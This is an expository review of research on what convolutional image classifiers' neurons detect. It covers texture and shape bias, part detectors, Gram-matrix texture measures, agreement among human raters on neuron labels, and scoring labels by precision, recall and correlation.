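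A network can classify images well without using large shapes. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) changed ResNet-50 so that its last convolutional layer had a receptive field of only 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image's area. This network, called BagNet, scores each patch separately for every class and averages the scores. It cannot use the positions of patches relative to one another, so a picture of five loose wheels could score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a whole bicycle. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring classes for 87.6% of images, compared with about 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A version with patches of 17 by 17 pixels still matched AlexNet.

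The BagNets show that a network can classify ImageNet images without detecting the layout of a whole animal. They are weaker evidence that classifiers rely on texture, because a small patch can contain a part. The patches that contributed most to "flamingo" showed beaks, and those for "tench", a large fish, often showed the fingers of the person holding the fish.

Brendel and Bethge tested whether ordinary networks work like BagNets by covering patches of an image one at a time and then all together. If a network simply adds up local evidence, the effects of covering each patch separately should add up to the effect of covering them all. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than about 30 pixels apart, but less true of deeper and more accurate networks.

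### Objections to the texture account

Some of the preference for texture may come from how the test pictures were made. Style transfer covers the whole picture, so the elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced the background with white and then gradually restored it, and ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion. It also rose with the size of the object, perhaps because doubling an object's width and height doubles the length of its outline but quadruples its area.

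Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) add two more objections in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The "texture" in these pictures often includes colour and pieces of outline, so a network that classifies them by "texture" may be responding to either. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

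Their own experiment avoids the conflict between cues by weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy remains. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid of squares and shuffling the squares. A 3 × 3 grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up smaller shapes. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by turning the images grey. Twenty people took the same test, this time with written category names. The table gives accuracy as a share of that on the original images.

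| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. The drop to 28% is hard to explain if a network uses only texture, since shuffling the pieces of an image leaves its textures largely intact.

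But the distortions in these columns are not equally severe. By the paper's measures, a similar smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the edge structure. A stronger filter might have hurt the networks more, but it would also have blurred the shapes. Shuffling also adds straight edges where the pieces meet, and the modern training recipes may have included similar distortions, which would make those networks look less dependent on shape than they are. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

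The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. The BagNets and the 3 × 3 shuffle both indicate that a classifier can do well without the overall outline. The two sides differ largely over what to call the smaller structures. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so a picture packed with bottles counts as a bottle texture, even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would call the outline of a bottle's neck local shape. A neuron that responds to bottle necks could therefore contribute to a "texture" result in one experiment and a "shape" result in the other.

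### From a network's answer to a single neuron

Neither experiment measured individual neurons, and a network's classification doesn't reliably show what they detect. Suppose the score for "elephant" is 3 times the activation of a wrinkled-skin neuron, and the score for "cat" is 2 times the activation of a cat's-head neuron. An image of a cat with elephant skin might give both neurons an activation of 1. The network would then classify the image as "elephant", by a score of 3 to 2, even though the head neuron responded to the cat's shape as strongly as it would in an ordinary photograph.

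Something like this may happen in real networks. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues interpret the research since 2018 as showing that the layers contain information about both shape and texture, and that the preference for texture arises mainly in the last step, which turns the activations into class scores.

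If every neuron in a layer responded to a shuffled image exactly as it did to the original, the network would give the same answer. A large fall in accuracy on shuffled images therefore means that some neurons are sensitive to the arrangement of the pieces, or at least to the cuts, but it doesn't show which ones. Steady accuracy doesn't show that the neurons are insensitive to shuffling, because a network can keep giving the right answer while many of its neurons change their responses.

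### Looking for parts in AlexNet

A more direct approach is to check whether neurons respond where the parts are. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) used photographs in which annotators had outlined 105 parts, such as a cat's ear or a bicycle's saddle, across 16 kinds of object. Its main network was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and then trained further to locate objects.

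The researchers treated each peak in a neuron's activation map as a detection of a part. To make detection easier, they showed the network only crops around the right kind of object, trained a small program to move and resize the box around each peak to fit the part, and used another program to search for the combination of neurons that worked best together. They scored the results by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when the detections find most instances of a part with few false alarms. They counted a part as having emerged if the best combination scored above 30.

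In the last convolutional layer, 34 of the 105 parts passed. If a combination only had to find half the instances of a part, regardless of false alarms, 71 would have passed. Many combinations evidently responded to many other things as well as the part.

Even the 34 should be treated with some caution. In the first layer, the best single neuron scored 73.0 for the body of a bottle and 48.7 for a horse's torso, although its 11-pixel window was too small to cover either part. Most of each score must have come from the program that resized the boxes, presumably because a torso is usually in the middle of a crop around a horse. High scores for large parts are therefore poor evidence that neurons detect those parts.

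The evidence that late neurons detect parts is stronger for smaller parts. The best single neuron's score for a bicycle wheel rose from 14.2 in the first layer to 57.1 in the last convolutional layer, for a person's head from 6.6 to 58.2, and for a cat's head from 16.8 to 53.9. A neuron that detected only fur should respond to a cat's back as readily as to its face, and these false positives would lower its score. The cat's-head result therefore suggests that the neuron responded to something more specific than fur, but it doesn't show whether that was the arrangement of the head or a single feature, such as the tip of an ear.

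Two networks can locate parts about equally well and still differ greatly in how much they favour texture. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, AlexNet's average score for all parts in the last convolutional layer was 23.2 and VGG-16's was 22.1. But in the cue-conflict experiment, AlexNet chose the shape more than twice as often as VGG-16 when shape and texture conflicted.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues then showed people the ten images of each kind of object that most activated each neuron. For a given kind of object, on average, 7% of the neurons responded consistently to one of its parts, 3% to background such as grass, and 10% to something else, including colours, textures and pieces of parts. Most did not respond consistently to anything. Fifty-nine of the annotated parts passed this test, compared with 34 for the previous one. The researchers attribute the increase to people seeing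 only the strongest responses.

One neuron responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. Someone who saw only the cars would have called it a wheel neuron. All three are where the object touches the ground, so the neuron may have responded to some feature of that region, though the researchers could not identify it.

The part neurons were more important than their number suggests. When the researchers switched off neurons one at a time, only about nine of the 256 mattered much to any one class, and 40% of those responded to a part. The average class score was 69.2 with every neuron on. It fell by 48.6 points when all nine were switched off, and by 28.8 points when all the others were. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) argues that a neuron represents a concept only if it responds to the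 concept and removing it stops the concept from contributing to the prediction. These few neurons come closer to that standard than the rest, although the test measured only how well the network recognized a class such as "bicycle", not whether it had lost the concept of a part such as "wheel".

### What single neurons gain and lose with depth

If late neurons detected only simple surface properties, their activations should still reflect those properties. In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) measured whether they do in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They sampled 250 units from each layer, where a unit was one neuron at one position, and recorded their responses to 1,500 photographs. For each response, they also measured the image patch inside the unit's receptive field for brightness, contrast, the angle of its strongest edge, and the angles of its two strongest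 edges, as a measure of corners.

They then calculated the mutual information between each property and the activation, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the activation were unrelated to the contrast of the patch, for example, their mutual information would be zero.

Brightness information was already low in the first layer and kept falling. Contrast information rose until the third convolutional layer and then dropped sharply. Edge and corner information peaked in the fifth, and corner information declined more slowly than edge information. Information about the object's class stayed low through the first half of the network, increased in the last convolutional layers and jumped in the fully connected ones.

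Muratore and colleagues call the rise "distillation" and the fall "pruning". To test whether training causes the pruning, they kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and gave all later layers random weights. Contrast information continued to grow through the random convolutional layers, so training caused its loss in the fully trained network. Edge information fell even with random weights, perhaps because receptive fields grow, but it fell further with trained ones.

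The study rules out that late neurons are mostly edge or contrast detectors that cover a larger area of the image. It measured responses to neither textures nor parts, so it can't show which of the two late neurons detect. A neuron that responds to both light and dark fur, lying in any direction, would carry little information about brightness or edge angle, and so would a neuron that responds to dogs' heads.

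### Gram matrices and the texture left in late layers

To measure texture itself, de Paolis and colleagues used Gram matrices. A Gram matrix records which neurons in a layer tend to be active together, and leaves out where in the image this happens. The entry for neurons i and j is

G_ij = Σ F_im · F_jm

where F_im is the activation of neuron i at position m, and the sum runs over all positions. Suppose a stripe neuron has activations of 1, 1, 0 and 0 at four positions, and a brown neuron has the same. Their entry is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. If the same activations occur in a different order, such as 0, 1, 0 and 1 for both neurons, the entry is still 2. If the brown neuron is active only where the stripe neuron is not, the entry is 0. The matrix therefore distinguishes brown stripes from stripes beside something brown, but not one layout of brown stripes from another. This makes it a natural description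 of a texture.

de Paolis and colleagues applied it to 5,640 photographs that people had sorted into 47 classes, such as "striped", "scaly" and "woven". Network Dissection takes its 47 texture concepts from the same collection. For five layers in each of twelve convolutional networks, they computed a Gram matrix for every photograph, and a program grouped the photographs with the most similar matrices into 47 clusters. They then measured the mutual information between the clusters and the human classes. A perfect match would give log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits.

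The figure generally rose with depth and was highest in the last layer for most of the networks, but it never exceeded about 2.7 bits. At 2.7 bits, knowing which cluster a photograph belongs to would narrow the 47 classes to the equivalent of about seven equally likely ones. Clusters from late layers therefore match people's texture categories better than clusters from early layers do, but only partly.

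This result is consistent with texture labels becoming less common in late layers, because neurons labelled for objects can jointly carry information about texture, as in the example of sheep on grass. A Gram matrix can capture that information because it uses every pair of neurons, and a layer with 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs.

Some of the agreement may even come from recognising objects. If many of the "scaly" photographs show snakes, a neuron that detects snakes by the shape of their heads would also help group them. The clusters don't show whether neurons are responding to the heads or to the scales.

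The pruning that Muratore and colleagues found may also help. People call a surface striped whichever way the stripes run, so a neuron that no longer distinguishes vertical from horizontal stripes is more useful for recognising the class. This also explains how a late layer can do better than the early layer it is computed from. The late layer contains no new information about the photograph, but it places photographs of the same texture closer together.

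### Scrambling the picture

The Gram results show that late layers retain texture, and the AlexNet results show that some late neurons respond at the location of a part. To find out what a particular neuron responds to, a researcher has to rearrange the image while preserving its local texture. For the "dog's head" neuron, the researcher would cut a photograph of a head into squares, shuffle them, and compare the neuron's strongest response before and after.

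| If the neuron responds to | Pieces large enough to hold the nose | Pieces smaller than the nose |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | little change | little change |
| A nose-like blob | little change, if no cut crosses the nose | large fall |
| The arrangement of a head | large fall | large fall |

The test needs more than one grid, because a single grid could not separate all three rows. The right sizes also depend on how much of the image affects the neuron. After the last pooling step in a scene-trained AlexNet, the region that affected a neuron averaged about 72 pixels across, so the 75-pixel pieces of a 3 × 3 grid could leave much of what a neuron responds to intact. The cuts themselves may also lower the response, and shuffling a photograph of plain fur in the same way would show by how much.

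Texture synthesis avoids the cuts. It starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until the Gram matrices of the new image match those of the photograph, which produces the same surfaces in a different layout. Brendel and Bethge tested a whole VGG-16 on such images. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% on the photographs to 79.4% on the synthesised versions, many of which people found hard to recognise.

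Synthesis can produce complete eyes in the wrong places, so VGG-16's high score is compatible with neurons that detect small parts, as long as the later layers do not depend much on where those parts are. The 6 × 6 shuffle, which gave the very different result of ResNet-50's collapse, can cut through the eyes themselves.

Synthesis can mislead as a test of a single neuron if the image is made to match the Gram matrix of that neuron's layer. The diagonal entry G_ii is the sum of the neuron's squared activations, so the synthesized image must activate the neuron about as much in total as the photograph did. Even a perfect head detector would seem insensitive to arrangement, because the synthesis would have forced the image to contain something the detector responds to as a head. A fair test would match only the layers before the neuron, or use the Gram matrices of a different network.

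## Do people agree on what a neuron responds to?

Shuffled and synthesised photographs can test a label such as "dog's head", but someone has to propose the label first, and two people looking at the same top-activating images may propose different ones. Studies have found agreement ranging from over 90% to not much better than chance, and much of that spread comes from differences in the task. In some studies people voted on someone else's label, in some they wrote their own, and in others they marked which images contained what the label named.

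How much people agree on what a neuron responds to can depend on the task they are given. Suppose a neuron's strongest images all show zebras' legs. Three people asked whether "animal legs" fits would probably all say yes. If they wrote their own descriptions, they might put "animal legs", "black and white stripes" and "zebras". If they had to pick out every photograph that contains animal legs, they might disagree about a crab, or about a horse standing in long grass.

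### Approving a label

Zhou and colleagues collected votes on neurons from every convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet whose neuron types they had counted. The votes covered 882 of its 1,376 neurons, the ones counted as interpretable because a person's phrase for them had passed an earlier check. Where the three writers had disagreed, the researchers used the most confident writer's phrase.

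In the vote, a rater saw fifteen images with the active patches highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. The phrases came from the human writers and Network Dissection, in random order, and the raters did not know which were which. The table gives the percentage of yes votes, first for the human writers' phrases and then for Network Dissection's.

| Type of neuron | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
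|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 / 37 | 76 / 56 | 83 / 54 | 82 / 59 | 91 / 71 |
| Colour | 92 / 44 | 80 / 53 | 82 / 55 | 84 / 42 | 100 / 67 |
| Texture | 68 / 26 | 81 / 58 | 83 / 42 | 81 / 54 | 96 / 39 |
| Part | none | none | 92 / 85 | 94 / 71 | 88 / 75 |
| Object | 50 / 0 | 68 / 59 | 84 / 57 | 83 / 65 | 90 / 75 |
| Scene | none | 25 / 50 | 67 / 53 | 71 / 29 | 81 / 86 |

Raters approved 91% of the human-written labels in conv5, a higher share than in any other layer. Approval of texture labels rose from 68% in conv1 to 96% in conv5, and approval of part labels stayed between 88% and 94%.

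These percentages cover only the neurons whose phrase passed the earlier check. In conv5, 194 of the 256 neurons passed, so a 91% approval rate means that raters accepted the label both times for about 69% of the whole layer. In conv2 the equivalent figure is about 37%.

Some groups are also tiny, with only two object neurons in conv1 and four scene neurons in conv2. In the smaller groups, every percentage corresponds to a whole number of neurons (39% of the 23 texture neurons in conv5 is nine), so each neuron seems to have counted as a single yes or no. If so, the fall in approval for part labels from 94% to 88% is the difference between one rejection among 17 neurons and two among 16. It would also mean that the approval rates don't measure how often two raters disagreed about the same label.

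Combining the layers gives steadier numbers. Raters approved the human label for 42 of the 46 part neurons (91%) and 189 of the 231 texture neurons (82%). Zhou and colleagues concluded that textures are harder to label. The gap for human labels is modest and, with so few part neurons, could partly be luck. The gap for Network Dissection's labels is much wider, with 76% approved for parts and 48% for textures. Network Dissection had only 47 texture words to choose from, while people could write anything.

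A label that raters approve may not be the best one. If raters accepted 91% of the human labels in conv5 and 71% of the program's, they accepted both labels for at least 62% of the neurons. The two labels probably often meant much the same thing. But a rater looking at pictures of crosswalks could reasonably accept both "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines", and that vote would not help decide which one the neuron detects.

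### Naming a neuron freely

People agree much less when they write their own labels. MILANNOTATIONS, the dataset behind MILAN, contains three human descriptions of each neuron. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports that their average similarity, measured by BERTScore, was between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network.

BERTScore compares the meanings of two texts, so they can score well without sharing any words. A language model, BERT, turns each word into a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. The program pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. It then does the same in the opposite direction and combines the two averages, P and R:

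BERTScore = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

For example, suppose one person writes "red objects" and another writes "bright scarlet things". If "red" and "scarlet" have a similarity of 0.8, and "objects" and "things" have a similarity of 0.7, the first phrase averages 0.75. "Bright" has no close match in the first phrase. If its best match scores 0.5, the second phrase averages 0.67. The combined score is 0.71.

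Even unrelated English sentences get a fairly high raw score, so researchers often rescale the scores to put unrelated sentences near 0 and identical ones at 1. Averages as low as 0.17 suggest that these scores were rescaled. If so, the descriptions had more in common than random pairs of sentences, but not much more.

Some published examples show what lies behind the averages. Each row gives three people's descriptions of one neuron.

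| One person | Another | A third |
|---|---|---|
| the legs of animals | legs of birds and animals | upper portion of animal legs |
| objects that are in pairs | the edge of two round things next to each other | two of the same object next to each other |
| whiskers of animals and flowers | items with many thin lines in a row | lines radiating out from a common nucleus |
| chains, poles and animals | long, thin objects | brown snakes |

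In the top row, the three people plainly saw the same thing, although one was more exact about which part of the leg it was. The people who described pairs also had nearly the same idea but used quite different words. These neurons would lower the average score even though people largely agreed about them.

The whiskers neuron is harder to classify as a part or a pattern, because the answer depends on whose description you use. One person named a part, and the other two described an arrangement of lines that a whisker, a flower or a bicycle wheel might share. The descriptions in the bottom row even lead to different predictions, since a neuron that responds to brown snakes should not respond to a chain.

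The instructions made some of this variation likely. Workers had to summarise everything in the highlighted regions in one sentence, and were told that the regions might show one thing or several. They could do this by listing the contents ("chains, poles and animals") or by naming what the contents had in common ("long, thin objects"). They needed about 30 seconds per neuron and earned eight cents for each, so they had little reason to check a first impression against all fifteen images. The short test they had passed covered only two neurons.

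Agreement also varied by network, from a high of 0.27 for the AlexNet trained on Places to a low of 0.17 for the ResNet-152 trained on the same photographs. To describe a layer of 256 neurons, people used 297 different words for the AlexNet and 633 for the ResNet. That could mean that the ResNet's neurons respond to a greater variety of things, or that people were less sure what to call them.

### When a program agrees with people better than people do

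Researchers have also tested labelling programs against the human labels in this dataset. For four classifiers, how well people agree with each other can be compared with how well two programs agree with people, both measured by BERTScore.

| Network | People with one another | Network Dissection with people | MILAN with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
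| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

MILAN was not trained on any descriptions of the network in question, yet its descriptions were closer to people's than people's were to one another's. The comparison may be slightly unfair, because a program's label might be scored against only the closest of three descriptions. A program can also score well by giving a typical answer. Suppose three people answered 1, 5 and 9. Pairs of their answers would differ by 5.3 on average, while a program that always answered 5 would differ from them by only 2.7 on average. Similarly, a label in the middle of a scattered set of descriptions can score well even if it is no more accurate than they are.

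Bai and colleagues, who developed Describe-and-Dissect, found that giving every neuron in the dataset the label "depictions" scored higher than any of the labelling methods. The word is slightly similar to every description of a picture, but it gives no information about what any neuron responds to.

This result points to problems with both the data and the metric. If the three descriptions of each neuron had been similar, a specific label could have matched all of them and easily outscored a vague one. A better metric would also give no credit for a word that fits every neuron equally well. A higher score on MILANNOTATIONS is therefore weak evidence that one method describes neurons better than another, at least unless the method also beats a constant label.

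### Marking the images that contain a concept

When people write their own descriptions, they can disagree because they see different things or because they describe the same thing differently. Giving everyone the same label removes the second source of disagreement. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Top Activations*, using labels that five programs had written for 100 late neurons in ResNet-50 and 100 in ViT-B/16. Paid online workers saw a label above fifteen images at a time and selected the images that contained the concept. Three people judged each of the 180 images for a label.

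The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − P_chance) / (1 − P_chance)

P is how often two raters give the same answer about an image. P_chance is how often they would agree if they answered at random but said yes as often as the real raters do. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

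Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare concepts. If raters say yes to 10% of images, two people answering at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the real raters agree 87% of the time, kappa is (0.87 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.28.

In the main study, kappa was 0.274 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.191 for the transformer labels. Some labels were hard to apply. MAIA sometimes produced "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything a rater could look for in a photograph. Kappa tends to fall when concepts are rarer, even if the raters are just as careful, so the transformer's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that its neurons are less clear.

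A smaller test used ten ResNet-50 neurons and ImageNet categories that the researchers considered fairly unambiguous. Kappa among online workers rose to 0.395. Three of the researchers then rated samples for the same ten neurons, and their kappa was 0.774. Recognising a category such as lizards takes no specialist knowledge, so the difference probably came mostly from the researchers' greater care and shared idea of what should count. They had also picked the categories themselves.

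### What a small error rate does to a rare concept

ImageNet already has a category for each image, so the smaller test could also measure how often the workers were wrong. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), estimated the error rate at 13%, based on five neurons and 300 images. The 2026 version used ten neurons with 600 images each and estimated it at about 23%.

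Even with an error rate of 13%, most of the images a rater marks will not contain the concept if it is rare. Suppose a concept appears in 100 images out of 10,000. A rater who is wrong 13% of the time will correctly mark 87 of the 100, but will also mark 1,287 of the other 9,900. Only about 6% of the marked images contain the concept. With an error rate of 23%, the rater marks 77 correctly and 2,277 wrongly, and the share drops to about 3%.

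A perfect label would score poorly under these conditions. If a neuron were fully active on exactly those 100 images and silent on the rest, its activations would have a correlation of 1 with the true presence of the concept, but only about 0.21 with this rater's answers at the lower error rate and 0.13 at the higher one. A low score in a study of this kind can therefore result from rater errors as well as from a poor label.

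Voting on top-activating images mostly avoids this problem, because nearly all of those images contain something the label could fit. But it doesn't test the label on other images. To cover a neuron's whole range of activations, a study has to include many images without the concept, and people may mistakenly answer yes for any of them.

### Pooling the votes

The usual way to reduce such errors is to ask several people and take the majority answer. With three people, this still accepts rare concepts too easily, because two yes votes count the same whether the concept is likely or unlikely.

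*Beyond Top Activations* uses Bayes' rule, which combines the votes with an estimate, made before anyone votes, of how likely the concept is to be in the image. If that prior probability is π, each rater errs at rate η, and k of m raters say yes, then

P(present) = π · A / (π · A + (1 − π) · B)

where A = (1 − η)^k · η^(m − k) is the chance of those votes if the concept is present, and B = η^k · (1 − η)^(m − k) is their chance if it is absent. The table works this out for three raters with an error rate of 23%.

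| Yes votes | Majority verdict | If the prior is 5% | If the prior is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | present | 66% | 97% |
| 2 of 3 | present | 15% | 77% |
| 1 of 3 | absent | 1.5% | 23% |
| 0 of 3 | absent | 0.1% | 3% |

With a prior of 5%, two yes votes leave the concept much more likely to be absent than present, because two mistaken votes are more common than a rare concept. The calculation keeps this uncertainty by counting an image with two yes votes as 0.15 of a lizard image instead of 1.

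In one version of the method, the prior is 5% for every image. In another, it comes from SigLIP, an image-and-text model that Linear Explanations can also use, which estimates the chance that each photograph contains the concept. Pooling cut the number of ratings needed per image about threefold. The researchers also used SigLIP to help choose which images to show. A random sample of a large dataset might contain no lizards, so they more often picked images that seemed likely to matter, and gave these less weight to compensate. Linear Explanations ranked first among the labelling methods however the researchers pooled the votes.

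The SigLIP version partly measures SigLIP's own predictions. The 2025 version let the prior go as low as 0.1%, and with an error rate of 23%, three unanimous yes votes would raise that probability only to about 4%. This is sensible if SigLIP is right, but human votes could hardly ever correct it when it is confidently wrong. In the smaller test, SigLIP without any human votes gave errors only about 15% larger than the combined method's, so adding inexpensive human ratings improved the result modestly.

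The formula also assumes that the raters make their mistakes independently, and the kappa figures suggest that they don't. If everyone had a separate 23% chance of misjudging each image, two raters would agree about 65% of the time, and kappa could not be higher than 0.29. The workers' actual kappa was 0.395. Some of their mistakes must therefore have tended to go the same way, as they would if a photograph really was ambiguous or if ImageNet's own category was wrong. Extra votes can't remove a mistake that most people make. (The researchers also tried a formula in which some images are harder than others, but it did slightly worse than the simple one.)

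### Birds

Another way to separate what people see from what they call it is to have them sort images before naming anything. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gave this task to five people, using photographs of twelve bird species. Instead of ordinary neurons, the researchers used features from a small extra network, which they trained for each species to reproduce the classifier's score from just five features. The pictures showed which region of the bird had activated a feature. For each species, people grouped the pictures that seemed to show the same thing and named each group.

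The five people broadly agreed about which pictures made sense. For most pictures, either all five gave a name or all five left the picture out. A typical person left out between 20% and 40%, often because the active region lay on the background or along the edge of the image.

The researchers compared two people's groups by pairing each group from one person with at most one from the other, choosing the pairs that gave the largest overall overlap. On average, 78% of the pictures that both people had named fell into paired groups. When one person's group could also match several smaller groups from the other, the figure rose to 91%, so much of the disagreement was about how finely to divide the bird. For example, one person's "wing" covered another's "open wing" and "body".

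Unlike kappa, these percentages don't correct for chance agreement, which could be considerable. If two people each put 90% of the pictures into one group, those groups must share at least 80% of the pictures, whatever the pictures show. The average for one-to-one pairing also varied, from 69% for the common tern and the mallard to 96% for the red-winged blackbird.

The names were less consistent than the groups. Even though the researchers counted "beak" and "nose" as equivalent, the share of paired groups with equivalent names varied widely from one pair of people to another. Agreement was higher when one name only had to cover part of the other, as with "wing" and "wing and eye". But one person's "eye" group was matched with another's "head and wing", perhaps because the first person looked only at the brightest spot in each picture while the second also considered the fainter regions.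 Hamidi-Haines and colleagues advise against relying on the exact words.

### Mammograms

Radiologists have agreed terms for what they see, which might help them agree on what a neuron responds to. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (Wu, Peck and colleagues, 2018), two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, all co-authors, examined neurons from four networks, including AlexNet and VGG-16, that the team had trained to detect cancer in breast X-rays. For each neuron, they saw the image patches that activated it most, along with the whole X-ray, and answered survey questions about whether the patches showed anything recognisable, what it was, and how it related to cancer.

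The researchers compared the descriptions of 134 neurons with BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for reporting on breast images, and found considerable overlap. The descriptions include textures ("fatty breast texture"), shapes ("masses with spiculated edge", meaning an edge with fine spikes) and places ("structure close to nipple"). The networks were trained only on whether a patch contained cancer, so none of these categories came from the training labels. But some neurons had no clear connection with cancer, and others mixed different signs, such as masses and calcium deposits.

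The paper gives no figure for how often the three experts agreed. It shows that experts can name many of the neurons, but not whether a different radiologist would have chosen the same names. The researchers also chose some neurons because their top patches mostly contained cancer, which biased the sample towards neurons that were likely to be recognisable.

A follow-up, *DeepMiner* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), checked experts' labels in a different way, by comparing them with radiology reports. It used the labelled neurons to generate explanations of a network's decisions, and these explanations correlated with the reports for the same X-rays. The reports existed before anyone looked at the neurons, so the labels must have captured something real about the images. However, such a correlation would still appear with a fair amount of disagreement over individual neurons.

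### Is it the people or the neuron?

Kappa rose from 0.395 to 0.774 when researchers replaced online workers as judges, which is the clearest evidence that agreement is limited by who does the judging. The neurons and their labels were the same, so most of the increase came from better judges. Given the size of the increase, results from inexpensive crowd studies are best read as a lower limit on how far careful people could agree about whether a clear concept is present.

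But those neurons had unambiguous labels. For an ordinary neuron, there may be no phrase that careful people would all choose. For example, MILAN mistakenly labelled one neuron in AlexNet's conv5 "noodle dishes", while the human description was "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". The images have little in common beyond colour, so neither a radiologist's training nor a standard vocabulary would help people agree. One person might list all four categories, another might mention only the animals, and a third might write "yellow".

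The bird study supports the same conclusion. When people sorted the pictures without knowing which feature each one came from, the most common group for a feature contained only about half of that feature's named pictures. The rest went into groups for other parts of the bird. Two people could therefore agree about every picture and still choose different names for such a feature, because any single name would leave out about half of the pictures.

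None of these studies had experts and online workers label the same set of neurons, some with one clear subject and others with several. That would directly compare the two effects. Experiments in which people predict a neuron's response from example images, without a label, avoid the problem of wording but not that of neurons with several subjects.

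## Does a label describe everything the neuron does?

Even if careful people agree on a name for the fifteen images that activate a neuron most strongly, the name may not describe how the neuron responds to other images. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers often use for such tests, has 50,000 images. Some that have nothing to do with the name may still activate the neuron moderately, and some that fit the name perfectly may not activate it at all. Neither kind would be among the top fifteen, so agreement about those fifteen can't rule out either problem.

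### Scoring a label on every image

Suppose a neuron has the label "wheel", and a researcher records its activation on 1,000 photographs, 100 of which show a wheel.

| Activation | Photographs with a wheel | Photographs without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 1 |
| 4 | 71 | 179 |
| 0 | 10 | 720 |

Three common measures need a threshold above which the neuron counts as active. Precision is the share of images activating the neuron that fit the label. Recall, also called the hit rate, is the share of images fitting the label that activate the neuron. The false-alarm rate is the share of images not fitting the label that activate the neuron.

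With the threshold at 5, 19 of the 20 photographs that activate the neuron show wheels, so precision is 95%, and there is one false alarm among 900 photographs. Anyone who saw only those 20 photographs would approve the label. But recall is 19%, because the neuron responds weakly or not at all to the other 81 wheels.

With the threshold at 1, recall rises to 90%, but the neuron is now also active on 180 photographs without a wheel. Precision drops to 33%, even though the false-alarm rate is only 20%, because photographs without wheels outnumber those with wheels by nine to one.

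Correlation avoids the choice of threshold. Let a be the activation on an image, and let c be 1 if the image fits the label and 0 if it doesn't. Then

r = mean of (a − ā)(c − c̄) / (s_a · s_c)

where ā and c̄ are the averages over all images, and s_a and s_c are the standard deviations, which measure how widely the values spread. A correlation of 1 means that the activation follows the label exactly, and 0 means no linear relationship. The wheel neuron's correlation is 0.55.

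Even a perfect label can score below 1, because c can take only two values, while activations can take many. If a neuron were active only on the 100 wheel photographs, at 10 on half of them and 2 on the other half, the correlation would be 0.82.

### A butterfly detector that misses most butterflies

The gap between precision and recall can be even wider in a real network. In *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They recorded the activations of 233 neurons in conv5 and nearly 5,000 units in the two fully connected layers after it, using about 720,000 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

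One unit in the first fully connected layer looks like a detector of monarch butterflies if we judge it only by the photographs that activate it most. Of the top 60, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 98%. Zhou and colleagues required only 75% to call a neuron an object detector in their 2014 study of scene networks. But the full set of photographs includes 1,241 of monarchs, and the 59 at the top are only 5% of these. The others are spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 don't activate the unit at all.

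Lowering the threshold finds more of the butterflies but also admits far more of everything else. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold that gave the largest difference between recall and the false-alarm rate. For this unit the difference was 0.82, but about 99% of the images above the threshold were not monarchs. They call that 99% a false-alarm rate, but under the definitions above it is 1 minus precision. Because 72 monarchs produce no activation, recall can't exceed 94%, so with a difference of 0.82 the false-alarm rate can't have been more than about 12%. But 12% of 720,000 photographs is about 86,000, compared with fewer than 1,200 monarchs.

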